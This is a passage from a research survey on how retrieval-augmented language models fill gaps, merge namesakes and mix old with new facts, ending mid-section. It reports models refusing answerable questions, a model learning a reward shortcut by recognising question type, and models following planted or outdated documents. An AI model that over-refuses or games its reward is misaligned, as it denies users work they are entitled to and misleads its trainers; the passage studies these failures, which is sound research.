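PFaithBench contains 3,344 pairs of contexts. For 1,000 questions that need facts from more than one passage, the researchers replaced one of the needed passages with an irrelevant one. For simpler questions, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the answer. Two students checked these rewrites and discarded about a quarter of them, leaving 762. The remaining pairs come from 791 questions that each have two versions of a document, one with the true fact and one with an invented fact in its place. The researchers removed the fact needed to answer the question from both versions.

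The prompt told each model to use only the context, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the context was insufficient. Another model then sorted the replies into correct (C), wrong (W) and abstaining (IDK). If *y*⁺ is the reply to the complete context and *y*⁻ the reply to the altered one, the main measures are:

- over-answering = P(*y*⁻ is C or W)
- over-abstention = P(*y*⁺ is IDK)
- leakage = P(*y*⁻ is C)

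The researchers also counted how often a model got both halves of a pair right, by answering correctly from the complete context and abstaining on the altered one. These are some of the averages over the four sets:

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without thinking | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
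| Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without thinking | 32.1% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

The study covers 39 open models, counting a model twice if it was tested with and without its thinking mode (in which it reasons at length before answering). By these averages, 34 of the 39 over-answered more than they over-abstained, though the paper's text gives 35. Qwen3.5-9B with thinking had the best result, but it failed on one or both members of more than a third of the pairs.

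Thinking raised over-answering in ten of the twelve Qwen models that were run both with and without it. It made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-2B and nearly halved the rate in Qwen3.5-9B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the general bias towards answering comes from training that rewards correct final answers and treats an abstention as a mistake. A model trained that way loses nothing by guessing. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the drop in Qwen3.5-9B.

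### Recalled details and invented ones

Leakage is meant to show where the supplied detail came from. A model that answers "1852" from the altered passage probably remembered the year from training, while one that answers "1870" probably made it up. Subtracting the leakage rate from the over-answering rate therefore shows roughly how often the model invents a detail.

In the Llama, Phi and Olmo families, about 40% of the answers to altered contexts matched the reference answer, compared with 30% for Qwen3.6 and 15% for the Qwen3.5 models with thinking. In the Qwen3.5 family, thinking raised over-answering from 35.3% to 46.6% but lowered leakage (answers that matched the reference) from 8.8% to 6.9%. The extra answers were wrong, so longer reasoning seems to have increased fabrication rather than recall. Within most families, larger models leaked more.

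The measure counts a lucky guess as leakage and a misremembered fact as invention. It also misclassifies answers on the documents with invented facts. One of these documents gives the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan. With that sentence removed, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Spanish". The researchers present this as a typical case of leakage, but their formula scores it as wrong because the reference answer is "Catalan". A model they had trained to answer everything had a measured leakage of 30.0% on the true documents and 1.8% on the ones with invented facts, although it over-answered nearly every time on both. The published averages therefore understate how often models answer from memory.

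### Training a model to notice the gap

Zhang and colleagues also trained several small models on such pairs by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the replies that earn a higher reward. With an altered context, a model earned +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. With a complete one it earned +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. The researchers then varied the share of training examples that had complete contexts. Llama-3.1-8B gave these results on the simpler questions:

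| Share of examples with complete contexts | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.4% | 6.0% | 39.5% |
| 0% | 2.2% | 80.1% | 0% |
| 25% | 9.6% | 15.0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 73.4% |
| 75% | 34.5% | 3.0% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |

More practice at either answering or abstaining made the model do so when it shouldn't. A balanced mixture of the two worked best in all three models the researchers tested this way. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following stayed close to their earlier levels.

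Balancing complete and altered contexts was not enough if they came from different sets of questions. In one run, every complete context came from questions that need several passages, and every altered context came from simpler questions. Llama-3.1-8B then over-answered 63.4% of the time on the multi-passage questions and over-abstained 61.7% of the time on the simpler ones. When the researchers swapped the sources, it over-abstained on 95.6% of the multi-passage questions and over-answered on 83.2% of the simpler ones. The model had learned to recognise the type of question, which predicted the reward perfectly, so it did not need to check whether the context contained the answer. Training on both contexts for each question brought all four error rates below 20%. Someone who trains a model to abstain using a separate collection of unanswerable questions could easily create the same shortcut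 and miss it, because the model would score very well on a test drawn from the same two collections.

### Gaps that retrieval leaves

PFaithBench creates gaps in its documents, whereas *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves documents unchanged and sorts them by whether they contain enough to answer the question. The paper defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. The answer needn't be true, so a rater can apply the definition without an answer key.

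A passage can be relevant to a question without containing the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about a story that the "404" web error was named after a room 404. The question asks which laboratory the room was in. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is highly relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory.

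Human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts according to whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition of sufficient context and one worked example, agreed with them on 93% of the pairs. Joren and colleagues then used the model to label about 1,450 questions from three standard test sets. In one of these, Musique, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context, although the test set's creators had supplied the passages.

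On the 52 questions that the experts had labelled insufficient, the models replied as follows:

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

With so few questions, each one is worth about two percentage points. The smaller model, Gemma, stood out more when the context was sufficient, answering 25.4% of the questions wrong, against 3.2% to 14.3% for the three large models. On Musique questions with sufficient context, Gemma answered 23.3% correctly, while the large models answered 74% or more correctly. A small model's errors therefore often come from misreading a good context, which better retrieval won't fix.

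Adding documents also made models less willing to abstain. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them. Some of that drop is intended, since the documents often contained the answer. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, which was wrong on 10.2% of questions without any context and on 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those with insufficient context, which may well be harder. PFaithBench avoids this problem by pairing, but it has no condition without documents, so neither study shows how much an irrelevant or incomplete passage increases guessing.

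The large models often answered correctly even when the context was insufficient. The paper reports that they did so 35–62% of the time on the three test sets, compared with 10–23% on the experts' questions, which the researchers had chosen to depend on the context. The researchers found several reasons. Some questions had a yes-or-no answer or only two candidates, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. In other cases the model could answer without the context, or the automatic label was wrong. Sometimes the context supplied most of a chain of facts and the model supplied the missing link. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context identified the game and gave Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

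A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore built a separate check that uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the risk of error from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The system withholds answers above a chosen level of risk, which could be low for a hospital and high for a creative writing tool. Compared with using the language model's confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2–10%, although the sufficiency label added nothing for Gemma on Musique.

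To keep costs down, the check used a smaller rating model that processed the context in pieces and labeled the whole context sufficient if any one piece was. This will miss an answer whose parts are in different pieces. The method is also designed for accuracy rather than faithfulness, so it deliberately allows correct answers that the documents don't support.

Joren and colleagues had less success with training. They took 2,000 Musique questions, changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context, and trained a small Mistral model on the modified set. Its abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples kept their original answers, and many of these probably had insufficient context too. If so, the model learned from them to answer without sufficient context, which is the habit the researchers wanted to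 remove.

### Other ways to damage a document

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) tested 18 models on three kinds of faulty context. For about 2,400 questions, a language model had removed the answer from the context. One passage gave the numbers of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who used public transport in 2015, but the question asked which group was larger in 2009. They prompted the models to reply "unknown" if the context had no answer.

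Every model did worse on these questions than on the original contexts, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%, although its score on the original contexts was close to the best. How well a model finds answers is evidently a poor predictor of how well it notices that there isn't one. Within a family, larger models did somewhat better.

The other two tasks concern conflict. In about 1,500 cases, the context contained two documents with different answers, such as two names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*, and the model had to reply "conflict". Results varied widely between model families, and the Phi-3 models did poorly. In about 1,000 other cases, a passage supported a false answer to a school science question, such as that wood is magnetic. This task tests for parametric override. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a later collection of hallucination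 tests, models often went back to common knowledge.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) damages questions or their context to varying degrees, using 176 methods in six categories. These categories include missing information, contradiction, and a mismatch in the level of detail, such as asking for a city's average income when the context gives two people's salaries. Each category has three levels of damage. A competent model should still be able to answer at the lowest level, but at the upper two it should decline and give a code for the reason. Leading models could answer the original questions from the undamaged context, so new failures should come from the damage.

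Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score for correct refusals on questions with a single document, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. These scores understate how often models declined to answer, because a model that declined but gave the wrong reason got no credit. Models did best when information was simply missing, partly because they also used that refusal code when other reasons applied. Nearly all of them failed on mismatches in level of detail. Both are forms of context interpolation as defined here.

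The lowest level of damage exposed the opposite fault, unnecessary refusal. With single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (a correlation of −0.78). Zhang and colleagues produced the same trade-off by changing the training mixture. GPT-4o's caution contrasts with the bias towards answering in PFaithBench. The prompt may partly explain this, because a list of refusal codes could encourage refusals.

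Up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4's refusals by less than one percentage point. This result and the mixed results for the Qwen models give no reason to expect that more reasoning will generally stop a model from filling gaps. The training method made more difference. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on preferences between pairs of answers had 3.4 times the refusal accuracy of one trained on example answers alone.

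### Inference and invention

People often want a model to infer a missing detail. Camila Cabello's page says that she was born in Havana, and Llama-3.3-70B answered "Spanish", reasoning that Spanish is Cuba's official language. Many users would find that answer helpful and "I don't know" obtuse. If the tests count such answers as failures, they overstate the problem.

Tests draw the line between inference and invention differently. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning from documents, has the strictest definition. It accepts a step only if the context supports it directly or it is a valid deduction "grounded entirely" in the context. A step can combine facts from two passages but can't add an outside fact. Joren and colleagues are more lenient. If a context has Ali living in Paris and taking a train from there to Marseille, they accept that Ali lives in France and not in Paris, Texas, even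 though this relies on a fact missing from the context, that Marseille is in France. They don't accept inferring that Bob was born in New York from the fact that his mother was.

No one could apply the strict definition literally, because even reading "21 days" as "three weeks" requires knowing how long a week is. The lenient definition depends on how probable an inference has to be, and Joren and colleagues give examples but no threshold. In the other tests, people or models judge each case. Zhang and colleagues relied on two students, and Ming and colleagues on a majority of three paid annotators. Muhamed and colleagues required several language models to agree unanimously that a damaged question met its specification. When a person checked samples, 93.1% of the single-document questions and 88.3% of the multi-document ones passed.

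The scoring rules can also conflict. Suppose a model replies that the singer's native language is unknown from the page but is probably Spanish, because the singer was born in Havana. This is arguably the most useful reply, since it includes both the gap and the reasoning. PFaithBench counts it as over-answering, because its judge instructions treat any concrete answer after a disclaimer as an answer. FaithEval would count it as correct because it contains the word "unknown".

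The line is clearer for many other questions. No reasoning from the altered Massachusetts passage leads to 1852. The share of wrong answers also limits how much the objection could explain, because a sensible inference should usually be right, so wrong answers are mostly not sensible inferences. On the three PFaithBench sets with true documents, Qwen3.6-27B over-answered 45% of the time, averaged over its two modes. Even if all its leakage fell on those sets, only 17% of its replies to the altered contexts were correct. Counting every correct answer as a sensible inference would therefore still leave an over-answering rate of at least 28%, more than 60% of the original rate.

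Plausible inferences are also least reliable where a document departs from the usual pattern. The answer in the complete Cabello document was Catalan. That fact was invented for the test, but real documents contain exceptions too, such as a shop that charges for return postage when most do not.

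## Conflation in experiments that mix passages about different things

In conflation, each detail in the answer comes from a document, but the model combines the details incorrectly. To induce this error, experimenters give a model passages about different things that share a name and ask a question that each passage answers differently.

### Why checking one fact at a time misses it

Suppose a collection holds short biographies of two invented women:

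- Ruth Calder, a botanist, was born in Leeds in 1902, catalogued the ferns of Madeira and died in 1971.
- Ruth Calder, a cyclist, was born in Hobart in 1948 and won a national road title in 1970.

Someone asks who Ruth Calder was. The model answers that she was born in Leeds in 1902, catalogued the ferns of Madeira and won a national road title in 1970. A common way to check such an answer is to split it into short claims and look for each one in the sources:

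| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Ruth Calder was born in Leeds in 1902 | The botanist's biography |
| Ruth Calder catalogued the ferns of Madeira | The botanist's biography |
| Ruth Calder won a national road title in 1970 | The cyclist's biography |

The answer scores three out of three, although it describes a nonexistent woman who became a cycling champion in her late sixties. The score is misleading because of how the answer is split into claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, so it includes the name, which fits both women.

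### Counting merged answers

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built *AmbigDocs*, a large test of this kind, from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. They split the articles into 100-word passages and looked for pairs about different namesakes whose longest shared run of words was four to nine words long. Such passages tend to have similar content without being near-copies. GPT-4, and later a smaller model trained on its output, wrote a question that the two passages answer differently. The researchers then searched the other namesakes' passages for more answers. The final set has 36,098 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found faults in about six.

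One question asks in which state Judge Day was born. The documents cover Charles Bernard Day (Alabama), Edward William Day (Rhode Island) and William Louis Day (Ohio). A complete answer gives all three states, each with the right man's full name. The researchers distinguish four kinds of incomplete answer:

- A partial answer gives some of the men with their states and leaves out the rest.
- An ambiguous answer gives one state without identifying the man, as in "Judge Day was born in Ohio."
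- A merged answer gives several states without keeping the men apart, as in "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio."
- The model may also give no answer.

A program sorts the answers by looking for each man's state and the part of his name that the others don't share. If it finds both for every man, it counts the answer as complete. If it finds two or more states without names, or some states with names and some without, it counts the answer as merged. On 500 answers, the program agreed with a human sorter nearly as well as two humans agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 against 0.85).

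The models received up to five passages, each with its article's title, and no worked examples. These are the shares of each kind of answer, with the merged share after the prompt gained two worked examples in the last column:

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | None | Merged | Merged, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
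| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 4.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 7.7% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 20.2% | 18.6% |

All five models merged different people into one in about a fifth of their answers, however well they did otherwise. For example, when asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, Llama 2 7B gave the dates of Joseph R. Grundy, 1929 to 1930, and then added "and again" with those of Felix Grundy, 1829 to 1838. The models invented little, since at least 84% of the words in each model's answers came from the documents.

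The merged share is only a rough measure of conflation. An answer that names one judge and leaves another vague counts as merged, though it may contain nothing false. The program can also miss conflation, because it checks only that the names and states occur somewhere in the answer. If a model swapped Charles Day's and William Day's states, the answer would still count as complete. The researchers noticed the same flaw in a related score of theirs, but found no such swap when they read 600 answers.

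They also gave the models one passage at a time. The answers then contained 77% to 86% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 39% to 63% when the models received all the passages at once. The models could read each passage well enough but had difficulty keeping several apart.

### Repairing the fact-by-fact score

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, looked at longer answers. They took 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, retrieved five passages for each name and asked models to write a biography with citations. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach.

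The usual score for such texts was FActScore, which splits a text into short factual claims and reports

FActScore = claims that Wikipedia supports / all claims.

The Hanley biography scored 100%. A score based on citations can also miss conflation, because each sentence can cite a page that supports it.

Chiang and Lee's fix, D-FActScore, first groups the claims by the person they appear to describe to a reader with no outside knowledge. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best fits each group and accepts a claim only if that article supports it. A reader of the Calder answer would see one woman, so all three claims form one group. The best fit is the botanist's biography, which doesn't support the cycling title, so the score drops from 100% to 67%.

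Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give the average number of people a biography appeared to describe and the average number whose details it used.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent people | Actual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
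| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person it found. Llama nearly always wrote a single biography, often combining two people's lives. The repaired score also reverses the ranking of the two open models, Llama and Tulu. Llama copied sentences closely from the passages, which raised its FActScore, while Tulu copied less but was better at keeping people separate. Model size made little difference, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scoring less than one point higher than the 13-billion-parameter version on an automatic version of the score.

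That automatic version is cheaper than human annotation and ranks models in the right order, but it understates how much they merge people. For Llama 2 13B, the gap between the two scores was 8.9 points with the automatic version and 16.4 with human annotators. The repair also needs a source already sorted by person, as Wikipedia is. On the open web, someone would first have to work out which pages are about which Ruth Calder.

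True statements can also form a false account when their order or causal links are wrong. Chiang and Lee mention a sentence that gives the height of Mount Fuji as the reason for Tokyo's population, an error their score would miss. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested a related case by splitting 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffling the events within each summary and having GPT-4o-mini write a smooth story in the new order. In one example, a man's violence comes before a breakup in the true version, but in the shuffled version a woman's outing with someone else seems to provoke the violence.

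FActScore separated true summaries from shuffled ones no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 50.5, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the whole text at once gave 64.2, the best result among existing methods. Detecting the shuffled summaries therefore requires reading the whole text, but doing so with a small model is far from enough.

### Blending, choosing and reporting both

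When passages give different answers, a model can choose one, report both or blend them. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of blending. A model was asked when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out. One source gave the correct date, 4 April 2017, and another gave 30 May. The model answered that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, turning one event into two. Each sentence in the answer cited a source that supported it.

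Whether to choose one answer or report both depends on why the passages differ, so the CONFLICTS benchmark labels the reason. It has 458 questions with about nine Google search results each. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled every question and settled their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. The last column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in thinking mode with an ordinary prompt, answered in the expected way.

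| Relation between the sources | Questions | Expected answer | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | State the answer plainly | 78.4% |
| They give different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them | 83.3% |
| They hold conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Report the debate neutrally | 36.2% |
| Some are out of date | 62 | Choose the newest | 74.2%, with the row below |
| Some are wrong | 5 | Choose the reliable one | |

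The second row shows that combining sources is not a fault in itself. When the question is who has the biggest airport, one source names King Fahd in Saudi Arabia, by area, and others name Atlanta, by passengers. A good answer gives both airports and the measure for each. Without the measures, the two claims can seem to describe the same airport.

Across six model set-ups, the search results supported 90% to 99% of the sentences, but only 59% to 68% of the answers took the expected form. Including the correct label in the prompt raised the share of answers in the expected form by 24 points on average. The models struggled to work out the label themselves, and the best did so for 65.3% of the questions. Cattan and colleagues also read 40 of Gemini's failures. Mostly, Gemini gave one answer where several were valid, favoured one side of a debate, or hedged where there was a single right answer.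 Blending was not among the common errors they list, so it may have been rarer in Gemini, although 40 answers is a small sample.

Many tests with conflicting passages can't detect blending at all. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Who*, wrote 5,152 questions about namesakes. In one example, a model must give George Washington's occupation from passages about the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. Qwen1.5 72B answered 95.9% correctly with one passage at a time, 28.2% with all of them together, and 66.8% when the prompt also warned of the conflict and gave examples. But replies are scored only on whether the right answers appear, so a reply that one George Washington was president, inventor and trombonist would get full marks. The low scores therefore come from missing answers. Qwen often chose one man and ignored the rest, while GPT-3.5 tended to point out that several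 people shared the name and ask which one the user meant.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a messier mix of passages. Its data set, RAMDocs, has 500 questions from AmbigDocs, each with one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each answer. It also adds up to two documents that replace the true answer with a false one, and up to two that are irrelevant or of poor quality. For the birth year of Michael Jordan, a model might receive 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the professor and a planted 1998. A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no planted one, so here the model must report 1963 and 1956 and reject 1998.

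The researchers also tried a debate method, MADAM-RAG. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares these answers and writes a summary with reasons. Each reader then sees the summary and may revise its answer, for up to three rounds or until nobody changes. This table compares the method with putting all the documents in one prompt:

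| Model | AmbigDocs, one prompt | AmbigDocs, debate | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The design is well suited to preventing conflation, because a reader with only one document has nothing to mix it with. It also fits the earlier finding that models read single passages well. But the aggregator still sees all the answers together and can merge them, and the scoring would not detect this, since "born in 1956 and 1963" contains both valid years. The gains on the messier data are also small for the number of extra model calls. With an average of 5.5 documents, three rounds take about 17 calls to the readers, plus those to the aggregator, instead of one call.

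Models tend to give only one account of a disputed fact even when they have no documents to choose between. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 recent models about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts 52.4% of the time and only one 45.3% of the time.

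### How many chunks, how similar and how cut

Adding passages generally makes it harder for a model to keep their subjects separate, though most of the evidence is about overall accuracy rather than conflation. When Lee, Ye and Choi added other search results to the correct documents to bring the total to five, GPT-4's score for pairing each answer with the right name fell from 0.47 to 0.36. In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini answered 49.1% of a set of ambiguous questions correctly from the single best passage and 46.8% from all the top passages. The difference is small, and better ranking may explain some of it.

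The balance of passages matters as well as their number. When a RAMDocs question had two valid answers, increasing the number of documents supporting one of them from one to three lowered Llama's score by up to 8%, because Llama tended to omit the answer with less support. In tests by Pham and colleagues, the number of namesakes had no consistent effect. When given no warning, six of eleven models did better on questions with more than four different answers than on those with fewer. The researchers suggest that models overlook slight conflicts.

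Similarity causes trouble during retrieval, because passages about two namesakes, or two nearly identical products, resemble the question about equally. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, report that retrievers with good scores on standard tests often do poorly on financial reports, legal codes and patents, where many documents are nearly alike. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, compared several small collections with planted faults and found that the collection with the highest average similarity between questions and passages had the lowest average score for consistency between answers and their evidence. None of these studies varied similarity while counting merged answers, so its direct effect on conflation is unknown.

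Cutting documents into short passages can remove the words that show what a passage is about. Cattan and colleagues first used Google's short snippets. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seemed to contradict each other. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. The researchers then switched to passages of 512 tokens. Single sentences are even riskier, because "she won the title in 1970" could refer to any woman in the collection. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) proposes putting the subject of the source passage in front of each retrieved sentence before the model reads it.

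Such labels probably help, but they don't always prevent conflation. The passages in AmbigDocs and in Chiang and Lee's test already carried their article titles, including distinguishing words such as "(swimmer)", and the models still combined facts about different people. A pipeline that discards titles when it splits documents into passages would presumably do worse.

### Newer models and other kinds of namesake

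The merge rates above come from 2023 models and may not hold for models of late 2026. Recent work gives only indirect evidence. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini decide whether a name such as "Munich" referred to an existing entry (the city) or a new one (the film). The model saw a short description of each existing entry and the fact in which the name occurred. It was right in 98 of 100 sampled cases where it had matched a name to an entry with the same name, and in all of 100 pairs of same-name entries that it had kept separate.

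The task is evidently easy for a recent model when it has a clear description and a single decision to make, but harder with many items and sparse information. *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) tested models on telling apart academic authors with the same name, using 50 authors and about 5,000 papers. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 76.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.5, again on a scale where 50 is guessing. Neither task involves writing an answer from retrieved passages, where the model has to keep people apart without being asked to.

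Most of the direct tests also use Wikipedia, where each subject has its own titled article, but company records are less tidy. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) includes pairs of nearly identical internal documents, one of which replaces the other, but its questions test whether a system chooses the current version. Mixing the records of two patients, the terms of two contracts or the features of two software releases is closer to what AmbigDocs measures. A hospital or company could copy the AmbigDocs design by pairing similar records and writing questions that each record answers differently. Unlike AmbigDocs, it would need to check each detail against the record it belongs to, because a swapped dose would otherwise pass.

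## Temporal confusion in experiments with old and new facts

An experiment on temporal confusion needs a fact that has changed, with both the old and the new version on record. Three situations can produce the error, and each needs its own kind of test. The kettle shop can illustrate them:

- The model's memory is out of date and the document is current. The model adds the receipt rule that the shop has dropped.
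- The search returns an old and a new document together. Last year's page allows 21 days and this year's allows 14, and the model answers "21 days" or "14 to 21 days".
- The model misjudges today's date. One page gives 21 days for orders up to the end of 2025 and 14 days for later ones. A customer asks in December 2026 for the current limit, and a model whose training data end in 2025 answers 21.

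### Stale memory and current documents

An early test of the first situation was FreshQA, a set of 600 questions from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), grouped by how often their answers change. The answers to "fast-changing" questions, such as which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres prize, usually change within a year, while the answers to "slow-changing" questions last several years. Another group of questions rests on false premises. The researchers put the questions to models on 26 April 2023, with and without Google results in the prompt. An answer earned credit only if every claim in it was correct and up to date.

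| Model | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Never-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 15.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with search results | 46.4% | 60.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 | 12.0% | 4.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 with search results | 59.2% | 77.6% | 94.4% |

Search helped most on questions where memory was likely to be stale, but GPT-4 still failed on about four in ten of the fast-changing questions. FreshQA doesn't show why. The search may have missed the current fact or returned an outdated page, or the model may have relied on its memory instead. Stale memory doesn't always lead to a false answer. Without search, GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions.

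Newer work suggests that models usually follow a single current document over their memory. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. Four open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families followed an up-to-date document in 97–100% of trials. The models already knew some of the current facts, so the rate could be lower when their memory is out of date.

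The same models also tended to follow documents that were no longer valid. In tests on medical questions that a model had answered correctly from memory, one outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. A single outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. These answers are faithful to their context, so they are not temporal confusion as defined here. However, they show that when a model follows a current document, this is poor evidence that it has checked whether the document is current.

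### An old page beside a new one

To study the second situation in *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. They picked out sentences in which a fact had changed and used a language model to write questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They tested models on 10,000 of the resulting 96,124 questions. Each prompt included the current date, the date each passage last changed, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

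In the comparison below, the model always received three passages. One version had the current passage and two irrelevant ones. The other replaced one irrelevant passage with an outdated one. The remaining replies gave no definite answer.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
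| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

The outdated passage caused these errors even though every passage had a date and the model was instructed to use it. When given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B answered 90.1% of the questions correctly with the newer one first and 75.1% with it last. Qwen did better with the newer one last, answering 70.0% correctly compared with 42.1% when it came first. A model that only compared the dates would do equally well in either order, so position must have influenced these models.

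This also limits a piece of advice from FreshQA, where GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the newest search results at the end of the prompt and 72.4% with the results in random order. Those scores suggest putting the newest results last, but Llama 70B would have done worse with that order.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which passage was current. When Llama 70B classified both passages correctly, it answered 4.2% of the questions wrong, compared with 72.7% when it misclassified both. When it identified the old passage as outdated but not the new one as current, it answered 35.9% wrong. Ahmed and colleagues likewise found that models sometimes identified a document as superseded but still based their answers on it.

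Retrieval often returns outdated documents along with current ones. When the search engine in HoH ignored dates, its top five results included an outdated document for 88.4% of the questions and a current one for 87.1%. Ranking older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70.2%.

HoH may overstate the difficulty, because its outdated documents are earlier versions of the same articles and closely resemble the current ones. It also counts all wrong answers together, so it doesn't distinguish a model that chose the old fact from one that merged the old and the new. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test on changing regulations, classifies answers in more detail. When researchers put a wrong value in the context, a grader records whether the answer adopts that value, gives the correct one, mixes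 the two or points out the discrepancy.

### Whether changeable facts are harder to correct

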